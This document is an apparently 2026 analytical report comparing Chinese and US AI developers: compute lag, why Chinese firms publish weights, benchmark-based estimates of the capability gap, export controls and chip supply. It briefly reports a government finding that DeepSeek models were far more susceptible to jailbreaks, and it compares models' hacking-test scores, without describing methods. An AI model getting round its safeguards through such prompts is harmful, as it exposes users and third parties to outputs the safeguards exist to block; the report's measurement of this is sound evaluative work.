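The compute used in large training runs had been doubling about every six months, or quadrupling each year. Better algorithms multiply that by 2.5, so the annual growth factor for effective compute, g, is about 10. Liang puts DeepSeek's compute at a twentieth of the US level, which implies a lag, L, of about 16 months, within his own estimate of 12 to 18 months. The growth rates are old and rough, but a company with so few chips could be that far behind without being any worse at research.

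This calculation assumes that the follower learns every new technique as soon as the leader does. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) also covers the opposite case, in which the follower learns nothing from the leader. If research capacity grows with the square root of compute, that follower needs half the leader's compute to keep pace, which gives it 71% of the leader's research capacity. With a twentieth of the compute, it would have only 22% and would keep falling further behind. A follower therefore depends on ideas spreading through published papers, staff who change jobs or, in some cases, distillation.

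Developers that follow the leaders also face fewer surprises. The developers that spend the most on compute usually encounter new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and have to decide what is safe to release before people have used similar models. By the time a follower has an equally capable model, people have been using similar ones for months, and the follower can find out what went wrong.

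A developer trailing the leaders loses less than they do by releasing a finished model's weights. Once the weights are public, any cloud company can host the model and charge less than the developer's own API, so developers with large API sales have the most to lose. According to Taboga, Moonshot's annual recurring revenue was about $300 million in June 2026. That is less than a hundredth of Anthropic's.

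The follower also has more to gain from openness, because it needs to win customers from companies that came first. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) presents a formal model in which a business gets better with practice at adapting an AI model to its needs, which ties it to its first supplier. The follower cannot change its price in this formal model, so it chooses how open to be. More openness makes its AI model cheaper to adapt, which helps it win customers from the first supplier. The leader's openness also makes the follower's AI model cheaper to adapt, which gives the leader a reason to keep its own work private.

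### Why Chinese companies publish weights

In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues at Stanford University (2025) studied developers' motives directly, examining four Chinese model families (Qwen, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5) and the companies behind them. They found that researchers who publish gain credibility in the international AI community, and that many of them think outside developers help improve a model by adapting it.

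The companies expect to earn money indirectly. Alibaba hopes that people who start with a free Qwen model will rent its cloud. Singapore's national AI programme chose Qwen3 as the basis for its flagship language model, which gave other customers in South-East Asia a reason to follow. DeepSeek and Zhipu have no large cloud business, so they work with partners who install the models for clients. By March 2025, at least 72 local government agencies in China had put versions of DeepSeek's models into their systems. Meinhardt and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet tell how much money these strategies will make.

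Companies also publish their models' weights because their competitors do. Baidu's chief executive had been one of China's strongest advocates of closed models, but in June 2025 Baidu released the weights of Ernie 4.5. Licences became looser as well. In 2024 Alibaba allowed only research use of some Qwen2.5 models, and DeepSeek restricted large-scale commercial use of V3. The licences for Qwen3 and R1, a few months later, allow users to do almost anything. A company that withheld its weights while the others kept publishing theirs could expect to lose developers to them.

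Government support matters too, but it is mostly indirect. Beijing has encouraged open-source AI since 2017 and now presents it abroad as a fairer alternative to US export controls and closed models. Meinhardt and colleagues found that the state has mainly created favourable conditions and has rarely paid developers to release open models. DeepSeek seems to have succeeded with little or no direct help. Meinhardt and colleagues also warn that a serious accident or a threat to national security could lead Beijing to restrict open models quickly. Open release is the Chinese practice that most worries people who want a rule on withdrawing dangerous models, and it may therefore be easier to change than it looks.

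### Who uses Chinese models

Free weights and low prices have attracted many users. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, describes a feedback loop in which wide use leads to improvements, which lead to wider use. By March 2026, outside developers had published more than 100,000 Qwen-based models on Hugging Face.

The most recent usage figures come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to models from many companies. It handled 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November 2026. Six of the nine most-used models were Chinese, and they accounted for 111 trillion tokens, or 53% of the total. The other three were American and accounted for 19 trillion, or 9%. A year earlier, only one Chinese model was in the top nine. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* reports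 these figures and notes that they exclude chatbot apps, cloud platforms and the developers' own APIs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell heavily through all three, so the Chinese share of worldwide use is probably much lower.

Open-weight models, most of the popular ones Chinese, handled 78% of OpenRouter's tokens in the week of 23 November, but closed models received nearly three-quarters of the spending, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). Customers therefore paid, on average, roughly ten times as much per token for closed models. Chinese developers may not receive all of what customers spend on their models, since other companies can host the published weights.

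Whether this division lasts depends on what customers need. Some tasks have a ceiling beyond which a better model adds nothing, such as filtering abusive messages when the filter already catches nearly all of them. Followers can catch up with the leader on these tasks. In other work, such as financial trading or a lawsuit, a small advantage over an opponent can decide the result, so customers keep paying for the best model. Customers on OpenRouter pay ten times more per token for better models, which suggests that much of the valuable work has not reached its ceiling, although Graylin thinks that 98% of customers don't need the last one or two per cent of performance. A Chinese developer that wants this business has to improve its models as well as compete on price.

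### Objections and replies

It is hard to compete on efficiency without also raising capability. A developer that finds a cheaper way to run a model can cut its prices or build a bigger model for the same money. Brookings reports that DeepSeek used a new attention mechanism in V3.2 to reduce the computation needed for long texts, and that the model came close to GPT-5 on difficult reasoning tasks while probably using far less compute. K3 was also a large model, with 2.8 trillion parameters.

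Defenders of the different-pressures view can reply that efficiency won't put a Chinese company ahead, because US developers can apply the same techniques to many more chips. That is probably right, but it also strengthens the objection, since publishing an efficient technique, as DeepSeek does, lets the leaders advance the frontier faster.

Competition on price can also speed up releases. Developers usually cut prices when a new design has lowered their costs, so a price war leads to a series of launches. Companies tend to make flagship models cheaper and more capable at the same time, though a small model built for speed is often only cheaper. Alibaba cut its input price by 25% when it released Qwen4-Max, and claimed that the model beat every other model in the comparison on 4 of the 16 benchmarks it published. According to Taboga, US companies responded to K3 with a rapid series of new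 products.

The claim that followers take fewer unknown risks is also incomplete, because a follower that knows what to test for may conclude that the leader has already done the testing. Tests of Claude reveal little about whether Kimi's safeguards work. Meinhardt and colleagues cite an evaluation by the US government's AI testing centre, which found that DeepSeek's models were on average twelve times as susceptible to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) as comparable US models. A company with few chips and little revenue also has a stronger reason to save on testing than a rich one. The leader's experience helps a follower recognise dangerous abilities, but each developer still has to build and check its own safeguards.

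Brookings named only Liang and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, as exceptions to the pattern of Chinese developers talking less about AGI. By July the founders of Zhipu and MiniMax had also publicly committed to pursuing AGI, so the exceptions now include most of the leading Chinese developers. How a company uses its chips is better evidence of its aims than what its founder says, but this objection still weakens the case more than the others do, because it concerns the companies' aims and not just their methods.

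Alibaba has withheld the weights of its best model, which would be hard to explain if publishing were a settled Chinese preference or a requirement from Beijing. Chorzempa notes that nothing in the Five-Year Plan stops Alibaba from becoming more closed. The economics of following explains the decision more easily, since a company publishes while it needs users and stops when it has more to gain by charging them. But if that is the reason, the pressure isn't specifically Chinese. Taboga reaches a similar conclusion from share prices. In the two days after K3's launch, Zhipu's shares fell 35% and MiniMax's 17%, while Alibaba's and Tencent's fell by about 1%. The start-ups sell little except models, while the larger companies have other businesses to protect them. Other news also moved the markets that week, including renewed fighting between the US and Iran, but it is unlikely to explain so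 large a difference among Chinese technology companies.

### If chips become plentiful

The prediction depends on whether Chinese developers behave differently because chips are scarce or because of their customers and government. If scarcity is the cause, a large supply of chips would make them more like US developers. They would train bigger models, charge more for the best ones and keep their weights private. They would also start to reach dangerous capabilities before other companies, and so could no longer learn from those companies' experience.

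If customers and policy are the cause, developers would use most of the new chips to serve more people at lower prices. They would keep publishing weights and adapting models for factories, phones and robots, and more compute would do little to speed up the arrival of AGI. Beijing would continue to limit imports of foreign chips whenever they threatened sales of Chinese ones.

Differences among Chinese companies give some support to the scarcity explanation. Alibaba, which owns China's largest cloud business, and ByteDance, which has advertising revenue, keep their flagship models closed, while the start-ups with the tightest budgets still publish their weights. But Tencent is rich and publishes strong models, and Alibaba released the weights of its previous flagship as recently as August, so the pattern rests on very few cases. The earliest sign of a change would be how a company such as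 Moonshot divided new chips between serving customers and training its next model, because it would make that choice months before releasing anything.

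## How far Chinese models are behind US models

The size of the gap matters to both views because it affects how cautious the leader can be without losing its lead, and how much a follower can learn from the leader's experience. On 3 December 2026, the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best public US model on one widely used scale. Most other estimates made during 2026 range from six weeks to eight months. The estimates differ mostly because they use different tests.

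### Points and months

One way to measure the gap between Chinese and US models is to compare the current scores of each country's best model on the same test. Another is to count the months since a US model first reached the best Chinese model's current score. When progress is faster, the same lag in months means a larger difference in scores, so one measure can change while the other stays the same.

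Score differences are easy to misread. Stanford University's AI Index 2026, a yearly survey of the field, gave the US lead as 2.7%. The figure comes from Arena, a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. Arena converts the votes into ratings like those of chess players. The best US model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model 1,464, and the difference of 39 points is 2.7% of 1,464. But the ratings only predict who wins, and the prediction depends only on the difference:

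chance that the US model wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

Voters would therefore prefer the US model in about 56 comparisons out of 100, which is a small lead. The percentage gap between the ratings means very little because the scale has no true zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the gap would fall to 1.6%, and if it subtracted 1,000, the gap would be 8.4%, but the prediction would still be 56% in both cases. The prediction measures only which answers voters like, and many people can't tell which of two answers to a hard question is correct.

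A lag in months is easier to understand but harder to calculate, because a Chinese model almost never gets exactly the same score as an earlier US one. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), a pseudonymous analyst's study of Kimi K3, describes three methods. Counting from the US model that scored just below the Chinese one overstates the lag, while counting from the one just above understates it. The third method is to draw a trend line through each country's best models and measure the time between the lines, which reduces the effect of irregular launch dates but can hide a real break in the trend.

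These measures are all backward-looking. The forward-looking lag is the time Chinese developers will need to match today's best US model. Anyone estimating how long a dangerous ability will stay limited to a few developers needs this number, but it is a forecast. It is longer than the backward-looking lag whenever Chinese developers are improving more slowly than US developers did.

### How an index combines tests

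No single test covers everything a model does, so most estimates rely on an index. The simplest kind is a weighted average of test scores. The latest version of the Intelligence Index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026), weights four categories equally (knowledge work, coding, science and general ability) and gives a score out of 100. This kind of index depends on which tests and weights people choose, and a point gained on an easy test counts as much as a point gained on a hard one with the same weight.

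The alternative comes from school examinations, where it is known as item response theory. The statistician treats models as students and test questions as exam questions, and estimates the ability of every student and the difficulty of every question at the same time. In the simplest version, a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty δ correctly with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

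Suppose one model scores 80% on an easy test with difficulty 0, and another scores 50% on a hard test with difficulty 2. Solving the formula gives the first model an ability of about 1.4 and the second an ability of 2. The second is stronger despite its lower score, and the first would get only about 35% on the hard test. The difficulties are estimated from the scores of models that took both tests. This method lets researchers compare models from different years that never took the same test. They need to do this because the leading models eventually get nearly everything right on any fixed set of tests.

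Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, builds its *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) this way. The index also estimates how sharply scores on each test rise with ability. It depends less on anyone's choice of weights, but it still depends on which tests exist, and scores shift as Epoch adds results.

### Estimates up to spring 2026

Using this index, with data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed US ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. DeepSeek-V3.2, released on 1 December 2025, illustrates how such a lag is calculated and how uncertain it is. It scored 144.6, which OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini had passed on 16 April, seven and a half months earlier. But Epoch's margin of error for V3.2 ran from 141.0 to 147.2. If the true score were 147.2, the lag would be about five months, and if it were 141.0,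 the lag would be at least ten.

Later results also reduced the score difference. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was 9.4 points ahead of V3.2 in Epoch AI's 2025 data, but 7.0 points ahead in the data Epoch published with its 2026 estimate.

*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that open-weight models from any country have lagged by an average of four months and eight points since January 2026. Epoch's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. The change from seven months to four does not show that Chinese developers caught up, because the seven-month figure includes 2023, when they were much further behind, and the open-weight figures include Meta's Llama models, which were for a time the best available to download.

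DeepSeek V4 Pro, from April 2026, is the best case for comparing methods because so many people measured it. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), ran it on nine tests in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and combined the results with item response theory. CAISI also calculated the lag that DeepSeek's published scores would imply. DeepSeek's technical report gave the company's own estimate. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb looked up when a closed model first reached V4 Pro's score on the Artificial Analysis index. NDTV reported that the UK's AI Security Institute compared V4 Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 with earlier closed models and found that the lag, which was six to ten months for most of 2025, had shortened.

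| Who made the estimate | What it used | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Nine tests, two of them not public | About 8 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | Comparison with earlier closed models | 4 to 7 months |
| DeepSeek | Its own assessment | 3 to 6 months |
| yaroslavvb | The Artificial Analysis index | 2.2 months |
| CAISI, from DeepSeek's scores | The tests DeepSeek chose to publish | About 2 months |

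DeepSeek could have used its scores to claim that it was only two months behind US models, but it didn't. In May, Liang told investors that the gap was 12 to 18 months, without explaining how he measured it. He may have been counting models that US companies hadn't released, or estimating how long DeepSeek would need to catch up.

CAISI's eight-month estimate deserves more weight than the two-month figures. CAISI committed to its list of tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's score on the science test GPQA-Diamond, so DeepSeek's honesty in reporting isn't in dispute. On CAISI's scale, V4 Pro scored 800 points, give or take 28, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 therefore solves it about 93% of the time, which is a much wider gap than 56 votes out of 100.

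There are reasons to be cautious about CAISI's findings, however. CAISI belongs to a government with a stake in the result, as The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* pointed out. The article also observed that CAISI's chart shows the gap widening over time, while the Artificial Analysis index shows it roughly steady. CAISI gave abstract reasoning, which it measured with one test, the same weight as mathematics, which it measured with three. That choice is defensible, but other weightings would also be reasonable.

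### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026, five weeks after Anthropic released Fable 5 and one week after OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol. In Moonshot's own results on 35 tests, K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. scaling01 noted that Moonshot's selection included no tests of cybersecurity, biology or long documents and no serious mathematics, and that 24 of the 35 tests covered vision or agents.

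Outside tests all showed that K3 was a large step, but they differed on how large. Arena's voters preferred it to both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for building web pages, according to Axios. Cross (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI Kimi K3 Scores 57 on Intelligence Index* that it scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index, three points behind Fable 5. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old.

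K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind US models on the Artificial Analysis index, because it fell between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. On the ECI, scaling01 calculated a preliminary score of 155.5 for K3, which placed it between two OpenAI models from February and March 2026, a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. The trend lines gave a lag of about three months on one index and six on the other. If these trends continued, Chinese models would overtake US ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never on the ECI. People can therefore support either the claim that K3 "erased" the lead or the claim that it changed nothing, depending on which index they use.

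After K3, Chinese developers released no flagship for about three months. They brought out small, fast models while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google launched one flagship after another. 佘 (2026) recalls in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that people in China began asking whether the country's models were finished. The lag grows by a day every day between Chinese releases and drops when the next model arrives, so an estimate made just after a Chinese launch will look better for China than one made just before.

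### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the new index

Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by giving K3 much more reinforcement learning, across what Kimi describes as hundreds of kinds of task, rather than by training a new base model. In Moonshot's own comparison, K3.1 Pro was roughly level with Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests models on programming tasks in a command-line window, Moonshot reported 65.7% for K3.1 Pro, 66.4% for Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for Astra. Franzen (2026) cautions in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Moonshot compiled these figures from its own runs and other people's, under differing conditions.

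In its own tests, Artificial Analysis measured a score of 67% on Terminal-Bench, slightly higher than Moonshot had claimed. The table gives some of its other results, as Franzen reports them, with the overall index in points and the rest in percentages.

| Outside test | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench-AA (tasks in business software) | 58 | 73 | 70 |
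| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 47 | 52 | 61 |
| CritPt (physics) | 23 | 25 | 32 |
| Intelligence Index, October version | 44 | 55 | 58 |

K3's score fell from 57 in September to 44 in October because Artificial Analysis made its index harder. Scores from different versions of the index can't be compared, but readers can easily miss the change because the index keeps its name.

The gains were very uneven. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, K3.1 Pro scored five times as high as K3, which had scored 13%. But on Moonshot's private test of long programming tasks, the score rose from 56% to 61%, and in physics it rose two points. Moonshot may have trained heavily on tasks that resemble Terminal-Bench, or more training may have fixed a narrow problem that made K3 fail there, such as running out of time. Either way, the 54-point jump overstates how much better the model became at programming.

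Before K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model was 12 points behind the leader on the October version of the Artificial Analysis index. K3.1 Pro was going to cut the gap to 3 points once its weights were released. But four days after it launched, Artificial Analysis introduced version 5 of the index, on which Opus 5.5 still scored 58 but K3.1 Pro scored 46, so the gap was 12 points again. K3.1 Pro also fell behind GPT-6 Astra. It had led 55 to 53 on the October version, according to Willison, but trailed 46 to 57 on version 5.

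Artificial Analysis had changed both the share of private tests in its index and the subjects covered. For the first time, most of the index (60%) came from tests with private questions or answers, which developers can't train on. The new index also gives 15% of its weight to Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of scientific research tasks. Moonshot had itself reported a score of 38.1% on an early version of this test, against 63.3% for Opus 5.5. If the later version gives similar results, this test alone accounts for almost four of the 12 points. The new gap therefore reflects partly a correction for tuning and partly a greater weight on science, but the published figures don't show exactly how much each contributed.

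Chinese models did well on one of the private tests, FrontierCode 2.0. It consists of 132 tasks from real open-source projects, and a model gets credit only if the project's maintainers would accept its change. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 28%, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 25.7% and K3.1 Pro at 25.5%. But V4.1-Flash scored only 32 points on the index overall, fewer than Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small model.

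### The position in December 2026

Artificial Analysis keeps changing the tests in its main index, so it also started a Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one continuous scale. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used this scale for the most recent estimate of the gap. For each open-weight model, it counted back from the day the weights came out to the first day a public closed model had reached the same score.

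| Model | Weights published | Lag on that day |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (US) | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo (US) | December 2026 | 175 days |

By 3 December, K3.1 Pro's lag had grown to 93 days. It scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached at the start of September, while the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best US open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, nearly twice as far as K3.1 Pro. A good part of the gap between Chinese and US models is therefore a gap between open-weight and closed models.

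Raschka's 93 days is the best current figure, but it does not quite measure how far China is behind. Customers could use K3.1 Pro through Moonshot's API from 23 October, 12 days before the weights came out. Counted from that day, the lag was 52 days instead of 64. Raschka also left out Qwen4-Max, which is closed, and MiniMax's M4, whose weights were not yet public. If either is better than K3.1 Pro, the Chinese lag is shorter than 93 days. The remaining problems affect every estimate, and most make the gap look smaller than it is.

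### Tuning to the tests

A developer can raise a test score without making its model much better at anything else. The questions may have leaked into the training data, or the developer may have trained the model on very similar tasks. Neither requires dishonesty, and any company that watches a public ranking will tend to work on whatever it measures.

*How far behind are open models?* tested for this by comparing results on nine public tests with results on eight whose questions are private. Open models were four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten on the private ones. DeepSeek's and CAISI's assessments of V4 Pro differ by about the same amount. Private tests may also be harder or cover different skills, so tuning may not explain all four extra months.

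It is less clear that Chinese developers do this more than US ones. SPAR Research (2026) compared 194 scores reported by developers with independent results for the same models. The developers' figures were five percentage points higher on average, and the difference between the two countries was not statistically significant. Such exaggeration should roughly cancel out when comparing companies' figures. But SPAR's comparison would not detect a model that really does score 90% on a public test but does worse on new questions. The blogger gleech suspects that Chinese models do generalise less well to unseen tasks, citing Yi, a model from the start-up 01.AI whose score dropped on fresh questions. One old model is weak evidence, though CAISI's results for V4 Pro are consistent with the suspicion.

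Tuning models to tests distorts the gaps between their scores more than their ranking. In *The Price of Intelligence*, a study of AI prices, Zhu (2026) removed every test that showed signs of contamination and found that the ranking of models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998. The gaps between models changed enough to shift Zhu's estimate of the yearly fall in quality-adjusted prices by 0.49 log points, compared with a total fall of 0.73. A lag counted from the nearest US model depends only on the ranking, so this kind of correction should change it less than a score difference. Rankings are not fully reliable either, since the new Artificial Analysis index moved K3.1 Pro from ahead of GPT-6 Astra to well behind it.

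### Different gaps for different skills

An average can hide the gap that matters. CAISI's results for V4 Pro, beside those for GPT-5.5, show how far the skills differ.

| Skill and test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 96% |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
| Fixing software faults (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 74% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, private) | 78% | 44% |
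| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, partly private) | 79% | 46% |
| Breaking into computer systems (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% |

GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro showed no measurable gap in competition mathematics, partly because both scored close to full marks. Such tests can't show which model would do better on harder problems, and K3's poor results on FrontierMath three months later suggest that there was a gap on those. On the hacking test, GPT-5.5 solved more than twice as many tasks as V4 Pro, although CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score from a sample.

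The gap in hacking ability matters more for safety rules than the average gap across all skills. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry built a version of Epoch's index from cybersecurity tests alone. The best open-weight model, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind closed models, compared with an average of four months for all skills. A government that learned of a new hacking ability from a US model would then have about half a year before anyone could download a model with a similar ability. That period is probably getting shorter. On an end-to-end hacking test run by Artificial Analysis, K3 scored 58% in July's version and K3.1 Pro scored 95%, ahead of the specialised model Daybreak Blue at 93%.

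Another way to compare models is by their time horizon, which is the length of task they complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones on this measure. Closed models had been doubling their horizon every 5.5 months, so the best closed model could handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74 times as long as the best open model could. If the horizon doubled every three months instead, the same lag would mean tasks 2.8 times as long.

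Open models had been doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. Mozilla campaigns for open-source software and would presumably welcome that. Small differences between fitted growth rates are also a poor basis for a forecast. Still, the figures are evidence against the idea that followers are bound to fall behind on longer tasks.

### Models that nobody outside can test

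Every estimate so far compares publicly available models. If US developers wait longer than Chinese developers to release their best models, the real gap is larger than estimated. One case shows how much this can distort the estimates.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview for a limited group of partners on 7 April 2026, but its employees had had access to a model of that name since 24 February. Using Anthropic's own figures, scaling01 estimated the model's ECI score at 161, about the same as the 160 of Fable 5, which became publicly available on 9 June. If the February model was the same one, which isn't certain, the public frontier was about three and a half months behind what Anthropic's staff were using.

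Counting Mythos Preview would not have changed K3's backward lag, because K3 was still well below it, but it does change the forward-looking lag. scaling01 used the trend lines to forecast that a Chinese model would reach the level of Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it, with a plausible range of about nine to 14 months. The trends for Moonshot and Zhipu alone gave dates in late December 2026.

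Those forecasts now look pessimistic. K3.1 Pro is above Fable 5 on the Progress Index. If the ECI gives a similar result, Moonshot passed the level of Mythos Preview on 23 October, six and a half months after Anthropic announced the model and eight months after the company's employees first had it. The two indexes gave different results for K3, so they may differ here too. Even on this favourable assumption, the lag is several times the 52 days that separated K3.1 Pro from the first public US model at its level.

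Chinese developers have unreleased models too, and outsiders don't know how long they usually hold a finished model before release. scaling01 guesses that more thorough safety testing in the US adds about a month to the true gap. If two companies both test and use their models internally before release, only the difference between their delays affects the measured gap, and that difference may be small in some months and large in others.

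### Could AI-assisted research widen the gap?

The estimates above describe developers that improve at a fairly regular pace, but the leading developers may be speeding up. In November 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, got access to Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It also estimated that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

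To illustrate the possible effect, suppose that a follower is three months behind when the leader doubles its pace, and that the follower continues as before. The table gives the usual lag and the leader's advantage in months of progress at the old pace, which corresponds to a difference in scores. In the last two columns, the follower also doubles its pace when it reaches the level at which the leader did.

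| Months since the leader sped up | Advantage, follower unchanged | Lag, follower unchanged | Advantage, follower speeds up too | Lag, follower speeds up too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 12 | 15 | 7.5 | 6 | 3 |

For the first three months after the leader speeds up, the lag stays the same because the follower is still covering ground that the leader crossed at its old speed. By the end of that period, the leader's advantage in capability has doubled, but anyone watching only the lag would miss the change. The advantage grows even if the follower later gets the same boost, though whether it stops growing depends on the follower.

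The public lag has not widened so far. K3 was 95 days behind in July, and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November. This is only weakly reassuring, because of the delay and because any acceleration would appear first in models that Anthropic hasn't released. In July, before METR's report, scaling01 had found that Anthropic was gaining about 25 ECI points a year, or 18 without Mythos Preview. Zhipu was gaining 16, and OpenAI and Moonshot 14 each. By these figures, Anthropic was pulling away from OpenAI as well as from Zhipu and Moonshot, so METR's finding can't be assumed to hold for US developers in general.

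METR's estimate has its own limits. Reinforcement learning improves performance most easily on well-specified tasks, and progress on vaguer work may be slower. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check it.

It is not yet clear whether Chinese developers get a similar boost. They too have said that their models speed up their research, as The Decoder noted in the spring. K3 provides some independent support for this, since in July it shared first place with Fable 5 at writing GPU kernels, the low-level programs that make AI chips run efficiently. Researchers need such programs for almost every experiment. But they also need chips to run the experiments on, and a company with a twentieth of the compute may soon have more ideas from its AI researchers than it can test. Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the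 evidence could help other developers speed up. If that is right, part of the advantage consists of methods that rivals could copy, and that part may last only as long as Anthropic can keep them secret.

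## How much Chinese progress depends on US models and chips

A US slowdown would eventually slow Chinese developers too if they advance mainly by learning from US models, but it would give them the lead if they advance on their own. Chips matter in either case, because Chinese companies still do much of their training on US-designed chips, which the US government can restrict whatever US developers do.

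### How a chip shortage slows a developer

A training run needs a certain number of calculations, so a developer with fewer chips has to wait longer or train a smaller model. A run that takes 30 days on 100,000 chips would take 600 days on 5,000, and by then the model would be out of date. A finished model also needs chips for as long as people use it. Moonshot turned new subscribers away in July rather than take more chips from its other work.

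The effect of a chip shortage on experiments is harder to see because the loss shows up months later, as improvements that researchers didn't find. Researchers test ideas on small models before using them in a large training run. With a twentieth of the chips, a team can run a twentieth as many tests, or the same number at a twentieth of the size, but an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one.

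Like serving customers, reinforcement learning needs chips to generate output, because the model has to make many attempts at every task. Nathan Lambert, who helps build the American open model Olmo, writes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that generating these attempts takes most of the compute.

Chinese chips can fill part of the shortage. They fall short for training but are becoming competitive for running models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction as Nvidia struggles*. This helps training indirectly, since a developer that serves its customers with Huawei chips can keep its Nvidia chips for research.

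### The export rules

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security explains that the US rules of October 2022 and October 2023 limit China's ability both to buy advanced chips and to make them. In December 2024 the bureau extended the rules to cover more chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor and feeds it data.

Under these rules, a Chinese company that could not import a chip could still rent the same chip in Malaysia over the internet. On 16 November 2026, three days before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department issued a rule called "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors". Data centres anywhere in the world will need a US licence to provide large amounts of advanced computing power to companies based in China, Macau or countries under a US arms embargo, according to ChinaTechNews'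 *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). The rule also requires licences for exports of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk of diversion to China.

Beijing condemned the rule and threatened countermeasures, and the Shenzhen meeting left the dispute unresolved (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Enforcement is also uncertain. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) describes a department eager to look strict after reports that it had ignored smuggling. The Trump administration is divided over foreign chip sales, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026).

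### How much compute each country has

Researchers usually count compute in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip that began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any of the largest US cloud companies owned, and that their share had fallen. Five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71%, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. The Chinese figure counts only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that mainland customers bought, so it excludes rented chips and chips from smaller Chinese makers.

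*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post from May 2026, tries to estimate how much compute Chinese companies rent and concludes that nobody knows. The table shows its figures alongside the OpenAI estimate from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. The figure for compute that Chinese companies own is 5% of the world total.

| | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Sold worldwide since 2022 | about 20 million |
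| Held by the main US cloud providers | about 16 million |
| Used by OpenAI | about 1.7 million |
| Owned by all Chinese companies together | about 1 million |
| Rented by Chinese companies from cloud providers | 0.67 to 9 million |

OpenAI alone uses more compute than all Chinese companies own. The upper figure for rented chips is more than half of the US cloud providers' total, so the true number is probably much closer to the lower figure. But even the lower figure equals two-thirds of what Chinese companies own, so the November rule could hurt Chinese developers badly if the Commerce Department enforces it.

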